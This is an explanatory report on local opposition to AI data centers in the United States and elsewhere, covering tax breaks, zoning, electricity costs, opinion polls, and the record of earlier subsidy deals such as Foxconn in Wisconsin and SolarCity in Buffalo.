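# Local opposition to AI data centers: tax breaks, jobs, electricity bills and the record of past development deals

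## What is an AI data center, and how is a deal with a host community made?

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. From the road it looks like a warehouse with an electrical substation next to it. A company that wants to build one usually needs approval from a town or county, and usually wants tax breaks. In exchange it offers tax revenue, jobs and, often, an assurance that the data center will not raise the neighbours' electricity bills. Many residents doubt these offers. Judging who is right requires knowing what the buildings cost, who taxes them and who gets to vote.

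Data centers already handle email, card payments and streamed films. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 review by the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, describes three kinds. An enterprise data center serves the one company that owns it, such as a bank. A colocation data center rents space to many tenants, who bring their own computers. A hyperscale data center serves one of the largest technology companies, which may own or lease the building. AI has mostly led to more and bigger hyperscale sites, because the graphics processors used for AI draw more electricity than ordinary server chips.

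The industry measures a data center's size in megawatts, the power the site can draw at once. Floor area is a poor guide. *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (Graham Sustainability Institute, 2026) starts the hyperscale class at 10,000 square feet, while *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) starts it at 100,000. *Aligning Data Centers with Sustainability Goals* (Great Plains Institute, 2026), a handbook for local officials, sets the threshold at 100 megawatts. For comparison, a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts.

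Older data centers typically need only one or two megawatts. New requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach 1,000 (one gigawatt), according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*. A few sites would need more, such as the one planned for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan, which would need 1,400 megawatts. Michigan's power plants had a combined capacity of just over 32,000 megawatts in 2024. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI.

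Developers and reporters often convert megawatts into a number of homes, but these conversions deserve some suspicion. The Great Plains Institute equates a gigawatt with a million households, while JLARC's figures for Virginia imply about 400,000. The difference probably comes from whether the calculation uses a household's average use or its use at peak hours.

### What a site needs and what it costs

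A developer looks for large, flat land near a strong power line, with fibre-optic cable and often a water supply. Campuses above a gigawatt can take more than 1,000 acres. Developers of modern campuses favour 230-kilovolt transmission lines, which rules out many poor rural counties. Water use depends on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses a lot of water, while closed-loop systems recirculate their fluid and use more electricity. According to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026), Google's project in Van Buren Township may use more than three million gallons of water a day, while the developer in Saline Township expects to use about 20,000.

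Distance from customers matters less than it did. Training an AI model, unlike processing a financial transaction, is not hindered by the delay in sending data across the country, so developers now consider remote places that could never have competed for a cloud computing site.

Most of the money goes into machines. In Virginia, construction made up about 20 percent of data center investment in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and computing and mechanical equipment 68 percent. For a typical one-gigawatt AI site, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. The paper converts each purchase price into a yearly charge that would repay the price with interest over the equipment's working life. A dollar spent on servers and networking costs about 24 cents a year, and a dollar spent on the building 13 cents, because the building lasts much longer. The whole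 site costs roughly $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Companies typically replace the computers about every five years, so a tax on equipment, or an exemption from that tax, applies again with each replacement.

### The taxes, and how governments reduce them

| Tax | What it falls on | Who levies it | Usual form of tax break |
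|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and use tax | Purchases, including each new set of servers | The state, often with a local share | Exemption in state law |
| Real property tax | Land and buildings, every year | County, city or township, school district | Abatement or PILOT |
| Business personal property tax | Movable business equipment, here mostly servers, every year | Local governments, where state law permits | Abatement, PILOT or a lower rate for computers |

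The "use" part of the sales and use tax covers goods that a business buys in another state and brings into its own to use. Without it, a company could avoid sales tax by ordering its servers from out of state.

State law determines which taxes a locality may levy. Virginia's counties can tax the servers in a data center, and some have earned a great deal from doing so. Communities in Ohio and Illinois cannot, according to the Great Plains Institute, so the same building brings them much less tax revenue. Property tax is also divided among several local governments. In Michigan, a township or city, a county, a school district and an intermediate school district all collect tax on the same parcel. Van Buren Township estimates that Google's project will pay an average of $9.3 million a year over its first 12 years. The township, whose officials face angry residents at public meetings, would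 keep $1.8 million of that.

A tax exemption frees a class of purchases or property from a tax. A property tax abatement reduces one project's bill for a set number of years. Under a payment in lieu of taxes, or PILOT, the company pays an agreed yearly sum that replaces some or all of its property tax. In many PILOT deals, a public agency takes title to the site on paper, which removes it from the tax roll.

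Some of these breaks go automatically to every project that qualifies, while officials negotiate others project by project. Virginia's sales and use tax exemption is automatic. A company generally qualifies if it invests $150 million and creates 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the average local wage; in distressed areas, $75 million and 10 jobs are enough. No county board votes on the exemption, and its cost to the state depends on how much equipment the companies buy. New York has both types. Its tax law exempts data center equipment from state sales tax, and local industrial development agencies, public bodies that exist to attract employers, have granted property tax abatements to individual large projects. Scott cites a count of 36 states with subsidies specifically for data centers.

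Forgone revenue is the tax that would have been due on exempt purchases or property under the ordinary rules. It overstates the loss from a tax break if some projects would have gone elsewhere without it. Economists therefore ask for the but-for share, which is the fraction of subsidised investment that would not have come without the subsidy. If a state forgoes $100 million, it has given up $10 million that it would otherwise have collected if the but-for share is 90 percent, and $75 million if the share is 25 percent.

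Estimates of that share are therefore disputed. In March 2026, while Virginia's legislature was considering ending its exemption early, *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026), a client alert from the law firm DLA Piper, attributed a figure of at least 90 percent to state bodies. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) draws on contrary research, which found that governments often paid companies for location decisions the companies had already made.

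The last term is the clawback, a contract clause that makes a company repay subsidies if it fails to keep its promises. It covers only the promises in the contract, so a clawback tied to jobs does not help a town whose complaint is about revenue.

The subject is mainly American, partly because the United States has more than 5,400 data centers by industry estimates, compared with roughly 450 to 530 each in Germany, Britain and China. These counts don't use a standard definition. American localities also depend heavily on taxes that they levy themselves and can bargain away. In many other countries, a town council has less to gain from a data center and less to offer it. For example, the central government sets the business property tax rate in England, and European Union rules on state aid restrict tax breaks for particular companies.

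### From site search to construction

A deal begins well before anyone files an application. Site consultants approach state and local development officials without naming their client, while comparing several places. Officials often learn the details only after they sign a non-disclosure agreement. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) reports that developers in Georgia have filed the same proposal in several municipalities at once to find the quickest approval or the most generous incentives. Speed matters a lot in choosing a site. Mecklenburg County, in rural southern Virginia, won a Microsoft project mainly because it had already picked out a suitable site when the company began looking.

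The developer then reserves land, often through options. An option is a contract, usually bought for a fee, that gives the developer the right to buy the land at a set price by a set date. Only the landowner has to agree.

Developers also need power, so they usually consult the electric utility before they formally propose a project, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan. The utility may sign a contract before the state regulator sees it. According to WKAR's *DTE advances new data center agreements as Michigan communities set ground rules* (2026), DTE, which supplies the Detroit area, had 1.4 gigawatts of data center demand under contract in February 2026 and about 3 more in late-stage negotiation. WKAR also reported that DTE expected to file any newly signed deal with the regulator later in the year. The regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission, oversees rates and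 can attach conditions to special contracts, but it has no authority over where a data center goes.

Meanwhile, the economic development agency works out what the state and the locality can offer. The legislature has already passed any automatic state exemption, so it needs no further vote. A property tax abatement normally requires a vote by the city council, township board or county board, and sometimes by a second body. In Michigan, the local government approves the main industrial abatement before the state tax commission rules on it. School districts often have the most to lose because they tend to receive the largest share of property tax, but whether they get a vote depends on the state.

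Residents have often heard nothing about the project before this vote. Miklian writes that developers may commit to land options and infrastructure agreements before the public knows of a project, which gives them a reason to defend the site once it does. The stages also overlap. Lawyers who advise developers in Michigan write in the National Law Review that the path to a powered site "is rarely linear." Miklian reports that in Oregon the parties negotiated tax incentives, utility arrangements and land use as parts of one process, which made the project look close to settled.

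Neighbours typically find out when the project reaches a public agenda, for the incentive vote or for zoning. How much they can do then depends on the zoning code. JLARC sets out the possibilities under Virginia law:

- If the code allows data centers *by right* in a zone, the developer needs no special approval, and the locality cannot add conditions beyond those already in the ordinance.
- If the code requires a *special permit*, elected officials usually decide, often after a public hearing, and they can demand larger setbacks or lower buildings.
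- If the code prohibits data centers on the land, the developer must ask for a *rezoning*, which requires a hearing and a vote.

Planning staff advise on these requests, but the elected board decides. Loudoun County's board approved a project called True North after its staff recommended denial.

The Citizens Research Council of Michigan defends early confidentiality partly by arguing that major projects always come to public hearings and recorded votes in the end. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a by-right project in Virginia that relies only on the state exemption could go ahead without a local vote on its location or its tax break.

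States also set the limits of what a local board may do. Under what lawyers call Dillon's Rule, a locality has only the powers that the state expressly grants it. Under home rule, it has some autonomy. Under either rule, a state can use preemption, a law that takes a particular decision away from localities. A state can also add steps, as in the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment*, updated in 2026, which covers applicants for a rezoning or special permit who expect to need 100 megawatts or more. Courts can also be involved. The terms for the Saline Township project are in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court has approved.

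After zoning, the developer needs permits. State environmental agencies regulate large water withdrawals and emissions from backup generators, and in Virginia a project that disturbs wetlands typically needs permits from both the state and the US Army Corps of Engineers. These agencies apply technical standards and do not consider whether the community wants the project. Permits also secure the developer's rights under the rules in force on the day they are issued, so a stricter ordinance passed later may not apply to the project.

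One building takes about 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. A campus is built one building after another, which can take five years or more, and the county board that agreed to the terms may have been replaced by the time the last servers arrive.

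## How widespread is the opposition, and what do opponents object to?

Press reports on local opposition mostly rely on counts by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Its staff follow activist groups, local officials and social media so that clients can judge the political risk to a planned data center. It publishes short summaries for free and sells detailed reports to clients who worry about opposition, so it has some reason to make the opposition look big.

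| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Disclosed value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | "dozens" | $152 billion or $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The research ran from May 2024 to March 2025, but some disputes go back to 2022 and 2023. The last row comes from a September 2026 report, which TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) summarises.

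Data Center Watch calls a project *blocked* when development has definitively stopped, either because local authorities refused permission or because the developer withdrew in response to local opposition. It calls a project *delayed* when something has disrupted the original timeline but the developer is still seeking approval. A blocked project moves to the delayed list if the developer revives it, but a similar proposal by the same developer nearby counts as a separate project.

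These rules greatly affect the totals. Of the $18 billion in blocked projects in the first report, $14 billion came from one campus that the developer Tract had planned in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the Buckeye area three months later, this time with the mayor's support. The region may have lost little investment, but the full $14 billion counts as blocked. More than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects was the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which opponents were fighting in court.

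Opponents may not have caused some of the delays. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape," because projects also depend on utilities, regulators and the market. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a report by research firm Sightline that describes electricity supply as a continuing constraint. Some delays were also short. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission denied GI Partners a permit in March 2024, but the city council approved the project that August.

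News outlets disagreed about how the first quarter of 2026 compared with all of 2025. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) reported that the dollar value roughly matched the 2025 total, while The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* reported that the number of projects did. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, the summary both were describing, says only that the quarter roughly matched "the scale" of 2025. The dollar comparison is a bit generous, since $130 billion is about 85 percent of the 2025 total. That total is uncertain because Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* gives both $152 billion and $156 billion on the same page. It gives only "dozens" for the number of projects in 2025, so readers of the free summaries cannot check the comparison by number of projects.

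The average disclosed value per project also fell, from $4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Opponents may now be taking on smaller projects, or more of the developers may have kept their budgets private.

Two other organisations count only cancellations, and their dollar estimates differ by a factor of two. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that the climate company Relae found community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Relae valued them at $64 billion. Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and used zoning bans to stop four, and developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). For the same quarter, Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts canceled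 investment at about $130 billion. Heatmap says its figures are likely an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. All the trackers show that opposition has grown a lot since 2024, but their dollar figures are rough.

Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026. By the end of June, it had risen by only ten more. Some of the earlier rise may reflect wider coverage, since the first report examined only 28 states. The definition of a group is also broad, and includes a few neighbours who organise through social media, a Sierra Club chapter, or an organisation fighting a power plant that would supply a data center. Still, by mid-2026 every state except Hawaii had at least one group on the list.

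According to Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition*, groups targeted 30 projects in the second quarter of 2025, and 66 percent of the protested projects were blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch doesn't measure how often proposals go through without opposition.

### What the polls show

Polls reported in 2026 found that most Americans do not want a data center near them. Gallup found 70 percent opposed to local construction, according to Ground News' *Study*, a digest of press coverage. NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) reported in September that about two-thirds of the nearly 1,600 adults polled by The Economist and YouGov opposed new data center construction in their communities. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure.

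Opinion has also changed quickly in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. The share of people there who are comfortable with a data center in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026, a drop too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

A survey cited in Data Center Watch's first report found that a majority of Americans supported building data centers in general, but most were skeptical of projects in their own communities.

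Fewer people have firm views about particular harms. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, cite a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center:

| Effect of data centers on | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life of people nearby | 30% | 6% |

Negative views far outnumber positive ones, but on each question more than half of the respondents gave neither answer. Taken together with the polls on local construction, this suggests that many people who would oppose a data center nearby have not settled on a specific reason. They may dislike living near a huge industrial site, or may not trust whoever is proposing it.

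In a 2025 survey with much more favorable results, 45 percent of respondents expected a data center to have a positive impact on their community and 19 percent expected negative consequences. The company behind the survey, Airedale by Modine, sells cooling equipment to data centers.

The opposition doesn't follow party lines. Data Center Watch reviewed public statements by politicians whose districts had large projects under consideration. Of those who opposed a project, 55 percent were Republicans and 45 percent Democrats. Most large projects are in Republican states, so the gap doesn't show that Republicans are more hostile. Republicans more often criticise tax breaks, while Democrats more often criticise the environmental effects. Politicians in both parties worry about the power grid.

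Opposition also varies by place. Virginia had 42 of the 142 groups in the first report and nine of its 16 disputed projects. In some towns the issue has dominated local politics. More than 500 people attended a council meeting in Warrenton, Virginia, about a data center that Amazon wanted to build, and every council member who supported the project later lost their seat. But *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

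### The objections

Opponents complain about electricity bills, water, noise, the loss of open land, tax breaks and secrecy, and some object to AI itself. How often each complaint comes up depends on who is talking.

People who live near proposed sites often complain about noise. Data Center Watch's first report describes 16 disputes, and noise comes up in eight of them, water in four and the demand for power in three. Higher utility rates come up only once, in Cascade Locks, Oregon, where voters recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million project. Several disputes were about land or scenery. In Culpeper County, Virginia, for example, opponents wanted to protect farmland and a battlefield park. None of the descriptions lists a tax break among the residents' complaints, though a newly elected board in King George County, Virginia, reopened an agreement with Amazon that included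 one. These are short summaries of a few cases, and most of the disputes took place before electricity prices became a big national issue.

People who discuss data centers online have different priorities. Koyama and colleagues searched Reddit for terms such as "data center" and "server farms" and, after removing irrelevant posts, kept 798 posts with 102,328 comments. Two people labelled 300 of the posts as for, against or neutral. The researchers then had four AI language models label the same posts and used the one that best matched the human labels, DeepSeek v3.1, to classify the rest. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's average agreement with the two people was 0.66, compared with 0.79 between the two people themselves.

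The model classified 31 percent of the Reddit posts as against data centers, 12 percent as in favour and 57 percent as neither. Posts against drew about 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favour, but upvotes made up about the same share of votes on both.

The researchers then grouped the opposing posts by topic:

| Topic | Share of opposing posts | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce resources | 43% | The site would take too much water and electricity |
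| Siting and secrecy | 34% | Officials and developers made the plans without residents |
| Political opposition | 13% | Government should pause construction |
| Accountability | 8% | Residents would pay and companies would benefit |

Noise is not among the ten leading terms for any of these topics. This difference from the local disputes makes sense, since people anywhere in the country can worry about water and electricity, but only neighbours hear the fans and generators.

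The study's method probably inflates the resource topic. Its labelling rules counted any post that expressed concern about water, electricity, cost or health as opposition, even if the writer might have welcomed a data center on better terms. Posts that merely reported a project's rejection counted too. The model wrote a short explanation for each label, and the researchers sorted these explanations, rather than the original posts, into topics. Because the model was instructed to look for worries about water and electricity, its explanations were likely to mention them often.

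Reddit users are also not a representative sample of the people who live near data centers. Some posts concerned Canada, and a few national news stories attracted much of the attention. For instance, posts about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on new AI data centers were among the most popular, although politics was a small topic overall. The study is therefore better evidence of which arguments circulate than of how many people agree with them.

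Complaints about electricity bills are usually about who pays for new power lines and substations. Fortune quoted one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, as saying of that cost, "It doesn't go to the developer." Whether data centers have raised their neighbours' bills is a separate question.

Tax breaks seem to matter more to politicians than to most neighbours. No topic in the Reddit study is mainly about them, though "tax" is a leading term in the posts on siting and secrecy. Data Center Watch reported in 2025 that state lawmakers' doubts about subsidies had contributed to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota.

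Secrecy makes the other objections harder to answer. NPR reporters spoke to dozens of people in places with disputed projects and found that secretive deals and non-disclosure agreements had made residents more suspicious. One popular Reddit post was about a Wyoming data center expected to use five times as much power as the state's residents, without the public being told which company would use the facility.

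It is harder to tell how much of the opposition is about AI itself. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NPR that the backlash partly reflects fears that AI will take people's jobs or even eliminate humanity. Those fears don't appear among the Reddit topics or in the descriptions of the 16 local disputes. That may be because zoning boards decide on noise, height and traffic, so residents who dislike AI have good reason to raise those issues at hearings instead.

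### Who supports the projects

Construction unions often support data centers because their members get work building them. Landowners can also gain, since a developer may pay far more for a field than a farmer would. Both groups benefit early, regardless of how much tax the project later pays.

Local officials tend to support the projects for the revenue. In Loudoun County, Virginia, Phyllis Randall, chair of the board of supervisors, defends data centers for the tax money they bring, but calls them "a double-edged sword" for people who live nearby. Juli Briskman, a fellow Democrat, has led efforts to slow data center growth and is running against Randall in next year's primary. Randall's argument is supported by NPR's findings that data centers had helped some communities lower land taxes and had provided jobs.

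President Trump has been blunter, saying that communities that oppose data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor," according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). But a president has little control over zoning, and insulting communities is unlikely to persuade their councils.

Supporters may be underrepresented at public hearings. A lower tax rate gives everyone in a county a small benefit, while the noise affects only a few streets, so people on those streets have more reason to attend. The national polls suggest that this only partly explains the opposition at hearings, because they also include people who never attend one.

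Favourable Reddit posts offer little evidence about local supporters. Koyama and colleagues judged only 12 of the 96 posts usable for identifying themes. Five were about economic benefits, including some by people discussing technology shares, and four described uses for waste heat, such as warming a public swimming pool in Devon, England. One cited a claim that data centers in Arizona generate 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon of water as golf courses.

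### Disputes in other countries

Data Center Watch now also follows opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa. The best-known disputes abroad have been about electricity, water and land. Local tax revenue seems to have mattered less than in the United States, probably because local councils often have less to gain. In Ireland the main issue was the grid around Dublin, where the national grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centers in the early 2020s. Residents of Zeewolde in the Netherlands objected to Meta's plan to build on farmland, and Meta dropped it in 2022 after a local party that opposed the project won the municipal election. In Chile, residents of Cerrillos, part of Santiago, fought a Google data center over its water use during a long drought. Google's plan for Bissen, Luxembourg, raised concerns about water and electricity. New Brunswick, Canada, also had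 a dispute over electricity. In one of the Reddit posts, a user complained that provincial agencies were encouraging a 400-megawatt data center in Lorneville while an executive of the public utility was warning that the province could run short of power.

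## What did earlier development deals promise, and what did they deliver?

American states and towns subsidised factories long before AI data centers, and some of those deals are now old enough to judge. The most famous ones went badly. The owners of the first rural data centers, which opened from 2006 onward, promised few jobs and mostly kept their promises.

### Foxconn in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin

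In 2017 Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, agreed to build a $10 billion display factory in Mount Pleasant, a village south of Milwaukee, and said it would employ 13,000 people. The state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits over 15 years, $1.5 billion for jobs and $1.35 billion for capital investment. The credits were refundable, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2022), so Foxconn would receive cash for any credit beyond what it owed in state income tax. Local incentives and road building brought the possible public cost close to $4.5 billion, according to FOX6 News' *New Legislative Fiscal Bureau analysis shows cost to taxpayers for Foxconn* (2018).

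Even the fiscal analysis prepared for the Wisconsin Legislature (2017) projected that the state would still be more than $1 billion behind on the Foxconn deal in 2033 and would break even only in 2042–43. This assumed that Foxconn would hire as many people as it promised and that all of them would live in Wisconsin. If a tenth of them commuted from Illinois, which taxes its own residents' wages, Wisconsin would break even two years later. The analysts also considered press reports that the plant might employ only about 3,000 people. In that case the credits for jobs would shrink but the credits for investment would not, and the state's yearly gain would fall from $115 million to $27 million. At that rate, recovering roughly $1.7 billion in credits would take more than 60 years.

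The legislature passed the bill, but the display factory never went into operation. Foxconn built several large buildings and hired far fewer people than planned. By December 2020 it had not earned any state credits, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Audit Says Foxconn Loophole Needs a Fix* (2020). The contract had an unusually strong clawback that let the state recover up to $965 million, a quarter of it personally guaranteed by Foxconn's chairman, Terry Gou, according to Vorys' *The Top 10 Most Interesting Facts about the Foxconn Deal*. The state never needed the clawback because it had not yet paid anything.

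Wisconsin and Foxconn have since renegotiated twice. The 2025 totals include what the company had already done and earned under the 2021 contract.

| Contract | Maximum state credits | Planned investment | Planned jobs | Credits per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.85 billion | $10 billion | 13,000 | $219,000 |
| 2021 | $80 million | $672 million | 1,454 | $55,000 |
| 2025 | $96 million | $1.2 billion | 2,616 | $37,000 |

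The 2021 contract was a much better deal for taxpayers, and it let the state recover all the credits paid in a year if Foxconn defaulted. But Foxconn had already met the first target when the two sides signed in April 2021. The contract required 481 jobs at the end of 2020, and Foxconn had 579. More than a third of the money in the contract, $29.1 million, was available for 2020.

Foxconn also passed the later checks for which results are public. It had 768 eligible workers at the end of 2021, when it needed 747, and 1,242 at the end of 2024, when it needed 1,163. By then it had invested nearly $717 million and qualified for $62.9 million in credits, according to WEDC (2025), the state's economic development agency. Schulz (2026) reports in *Foxconn Claims It Will Add 700 Jobs in Wisconsin* that the company now makes AI servers and plans to add about 700 jobs by mid-2027. Even if it reaches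 its 2029 target, it will employ about a fifth as many people as it promised in 2017.

### What the village risked

Mount Pleasant took a bigger risk for its size than the state did. It created a tax increment district, where a local government borrows to prepare land and repays the debt from property tax on the land's increase in value. Schools and other local governments get none of that extra tax until the district closes. The arrangement allowed the village to borrow $911 million on an annual budget of $23 million, according to Fortune (2022). But the village and Racine County owed about $350 million at the end of 2018, according to the *Annual Tax Incremental District Report* (2025) by Ehlers, the village's financial adviser.

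Much of the money went toward buying land. The village offered homeowners 140 percent of market value and paid $50,000 an acre for vacant land, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Answers to Submitted Public Questions* (2022). It also agreed to cover any shortfall between water sales and the cost of new waterworks. Those works needed about $38 million in extra revenue by 2039, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Mount Pleasant Charged For Foxconn Water Shortfall*.

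The local contract protected the village fairly well. Foxconn paid $60 million up front and about $7.3 million a year in special assessments, which are charges on its land that repay the county's bonds. Most importantly, it guaranteed its campus a taxable value of at least $1.4 billion from 2023 to 2047. If the value fell short, Foxconn would pay the missing tax whether or not it finished the project, according to Racine County. A separate $100 million local grant to Foxconn lapsed because it depended on the original job targets.

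The value fell far short. By January 2025, Foxconn's part of the district had added only about $410 million in taxable value. The company made nearly $30 million in make-up payments for 2023 and 2024 (Conquest-Ware, 2026, *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025*). But Ehlers projects that between 2036 and 2038 the village will return all the make-up payments, which total about $45 million including one expected in 2026. The guarantee therefore works more like an interest-free loan to the village than a penalty, though it still protected the village when it most needed cash.

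In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay just over $50 million for 315 acres that the village had set aside for Foxconn, and it later agreed to buy about 1,000 more. The village planned to use $24 million of the proceeds to pay off county bonds for the land, according to the *Microsoft Expansion Fact Sheet* (2023) from RCEDC, the county's economic development corporation. It also planned to withhold $16 million of the sale money it owed Foxconn, mainly to cover Foxconn's first make-up payment.

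By January 2025, with Microsoft's first data center still under construction, the area around it had added $939 million in taxable value, more than twice as much as Foxconn's area. Microsoft finished that building in the summer of 2026, and the village has approved up to 15 (Lehr, 2026, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*). Ehlers expects the district to pay off its costs and close in 2039, eight years before its original deadline. That forecast excludes Microsoft's second phase.

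Accounts differ on whether the Microsoft deal included public incentives. In 2023 WPR reported that the project came with none. But the Village of Mount Pleasant's September 2026 statement, *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*, describes a 2023 agreement with incentives of up to $5 million a year, and Ehlers' projection shows $115 million going to Microsoft over the life of the district. WPR may have been describing a different agreement, or may not have counted money that came out of Microsoft's own property tax. Microsoft has now redirected the yearly payment, and $4.9 million of it will go back to the village, which plans to use it to reduce property taxes and pay for expenses such as roads and fire engines.

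More than 550 people already work at Microsoft's campus. Mount Pleasant now has a growing tax base, but that took luck as well as a good contract, because nobody in 2017 planned on a data center boom. If Microsoft had not wanted the land, the village would have depended for decades on Foxconn's willingness to pay tax on buildings it had not built.

### The state-built factory in Buffalo, New York

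New York spent its money before SolarCity had delivered anything. In 2014 the state agreed to put $750 million into a solar panel factory on the site of an old steel mill in Buffalo. SolarCity, chaired by Elon Musk, would rent the factory for $1 a year, according to City & State New York's *Is New York secretly auditing tech programs?* (2019). The agreement called for more than 1,450 manufacturing jobs at the factory and more than 2,000 other jobs around the state, PolitiFact found.

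The terms soon changed. In 2015 SolarCity cut its forecast of manufacturing jobs at the factory from 1,460 to 500 and said the rest would be elsewhere in the state, according to *How Tesla bilks taxpayers* on Oligarch Watch, a site critical of Musk. Tesla bought SolarCity in 2016, and a year later the state raised its spending to $959 million.

Musk said his New York factory would make enough solar shingles for 1,000 roofs a week. Tesla's solar unit was averaging 21 installations a week, according to analysts cited in The Wall Street Journal's *New York State Built Elon Musk a $1 Billion Factory*. Most of the state's solar equipment had been scrapped or sold at a discount, and suppliers never moved in nearby as officials had predicted. The state wrote down its investment by $883.8 million, according to Reason. An audit by the state comptroller found 54 cents of economic benefit for each dollar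 of subsidy. It also found that the development agency "did not perform comprehensive assessments" that would have justified such large investments, according to WKBW's *Scathing audit slams Gov. Cuomo's economic development projects*.

Tesla had 2,883 qualifying employees in New York at the end of 2024, against a target of 3,460, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s $1 Billion Buffalo Boondoggle Hits New Snag* (2025). It did not reach the target until early 2026, according to WAMC's *Controversial Tesla factory in Buffalo finally meets job requirements* (2026). Some workers in the building make parts for car chargers, and hundreds of others have worked there as data analysts, for lower pay than the factory workers. By headcount, Buffalo did much better than Mount Pleasant, but each job cost about $277,000 in public money.

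Some state legislators still want Tesla to pay $41.2 million in penalties for the years it missed its target. The governor's administration had not enforced the penalties. Collecting them would recover only about 4 percent of what the state spent.

### General Motors in Lordstown, Ohio

General Motors had built cars in Lordstown since 1966. In 2009, after a deep recession and the company's bankruptcy, Ohio approved tax credits to help keep the plant open and have it build a new small car, the Chevrolet Cruze. In return, GM agreed to keep the plant running until at least 2027. It eventually claimed about $60 million in credits.

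For several years the deal appeared to work. GM ran three shifts, and thousands of people had well-paid jobs. Then Americans bought fewer small cars. GM cut two shifts and built its last Cruze in March 2019, eight years early.

Ohio could have demanded all of its money back, and the state's attorney general urged it to. In September 2020 the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, the board that approves such credits, settled for $28 million and required GM to spend another $12 million on local needs such as worker training. Counting both sums, Ohio recovered about two-thirds of its subsidy. That is a good result for a clawback, though it did not replace the plant's payroll. The state had also received several years of production in return for the third it lost.

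An electric truck startup bought the plant, sold it to Foxconn in 2022 and went bankrupt a year later. In 2025 Foxconn sold it to the Japanese investor SoftBank, and the two companies said they would use it to make equipment for AI data centers. GM and a Korean partner opened a battery factory nearby, which brought back some of the jobs.

### The first rural data centers

Google opened one of its first large data centers in 2006 in The Dalles, Oregon, a town on the Columbia River that had lost its aluminium smelter. The river's dams supplied cheap electricity. An Oregon program for struggling rural areas let the town and county exempt the new buildings and servers from property tax for up to 15 years. Google kept expanding and now employs about 200 people there. Its tax savings had passed $200 million by the early 2020s. Under its early deals it paid modest fixed fees in place of the tax,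 but in 2021 local officials bargained harder and negotiated payments of about half the tax Google would otherwise owe on two new data centers.

The Dalles also went to court to keep Google's water use private after a newspaper asked for the figure. The city gave up in late 2022, and the records showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

Facebook chose Prineville, Oregon, in 2010. The town had lost sawmills and the headquarters of a tire company, and its county had one of the highest unemployment rates in the state. Under the same program, Facebook had to create only 35 jobs at 150 percent of the average county wage. It now has several hundred workers there because it kept adding buildings. The tax terms were less settled, as state tax officials moved in 2011 to value Facebook like a utility, based on the whole company and not just the local property. The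 legislature later exempted data centers from that method.

In Maiden, North Carolina, Apple promised in 2009 to invest $1 billion and create about 50 permanent jobs, plus work for contractors. The state rewrote part of its corporate tax law to attract the company. The town and county agreed to refund half of Apple's tax on real estate and 85 percent of its tax on equipment. Apple built the data center and later enlarged it, so it kept its promise. But the larger refund applied to equipment, the most valuable part of the project. If servers and other equipment make up three-quarters of a data center's taxable value, local governments keep about 24 percent of the ordinary tax under those terms.

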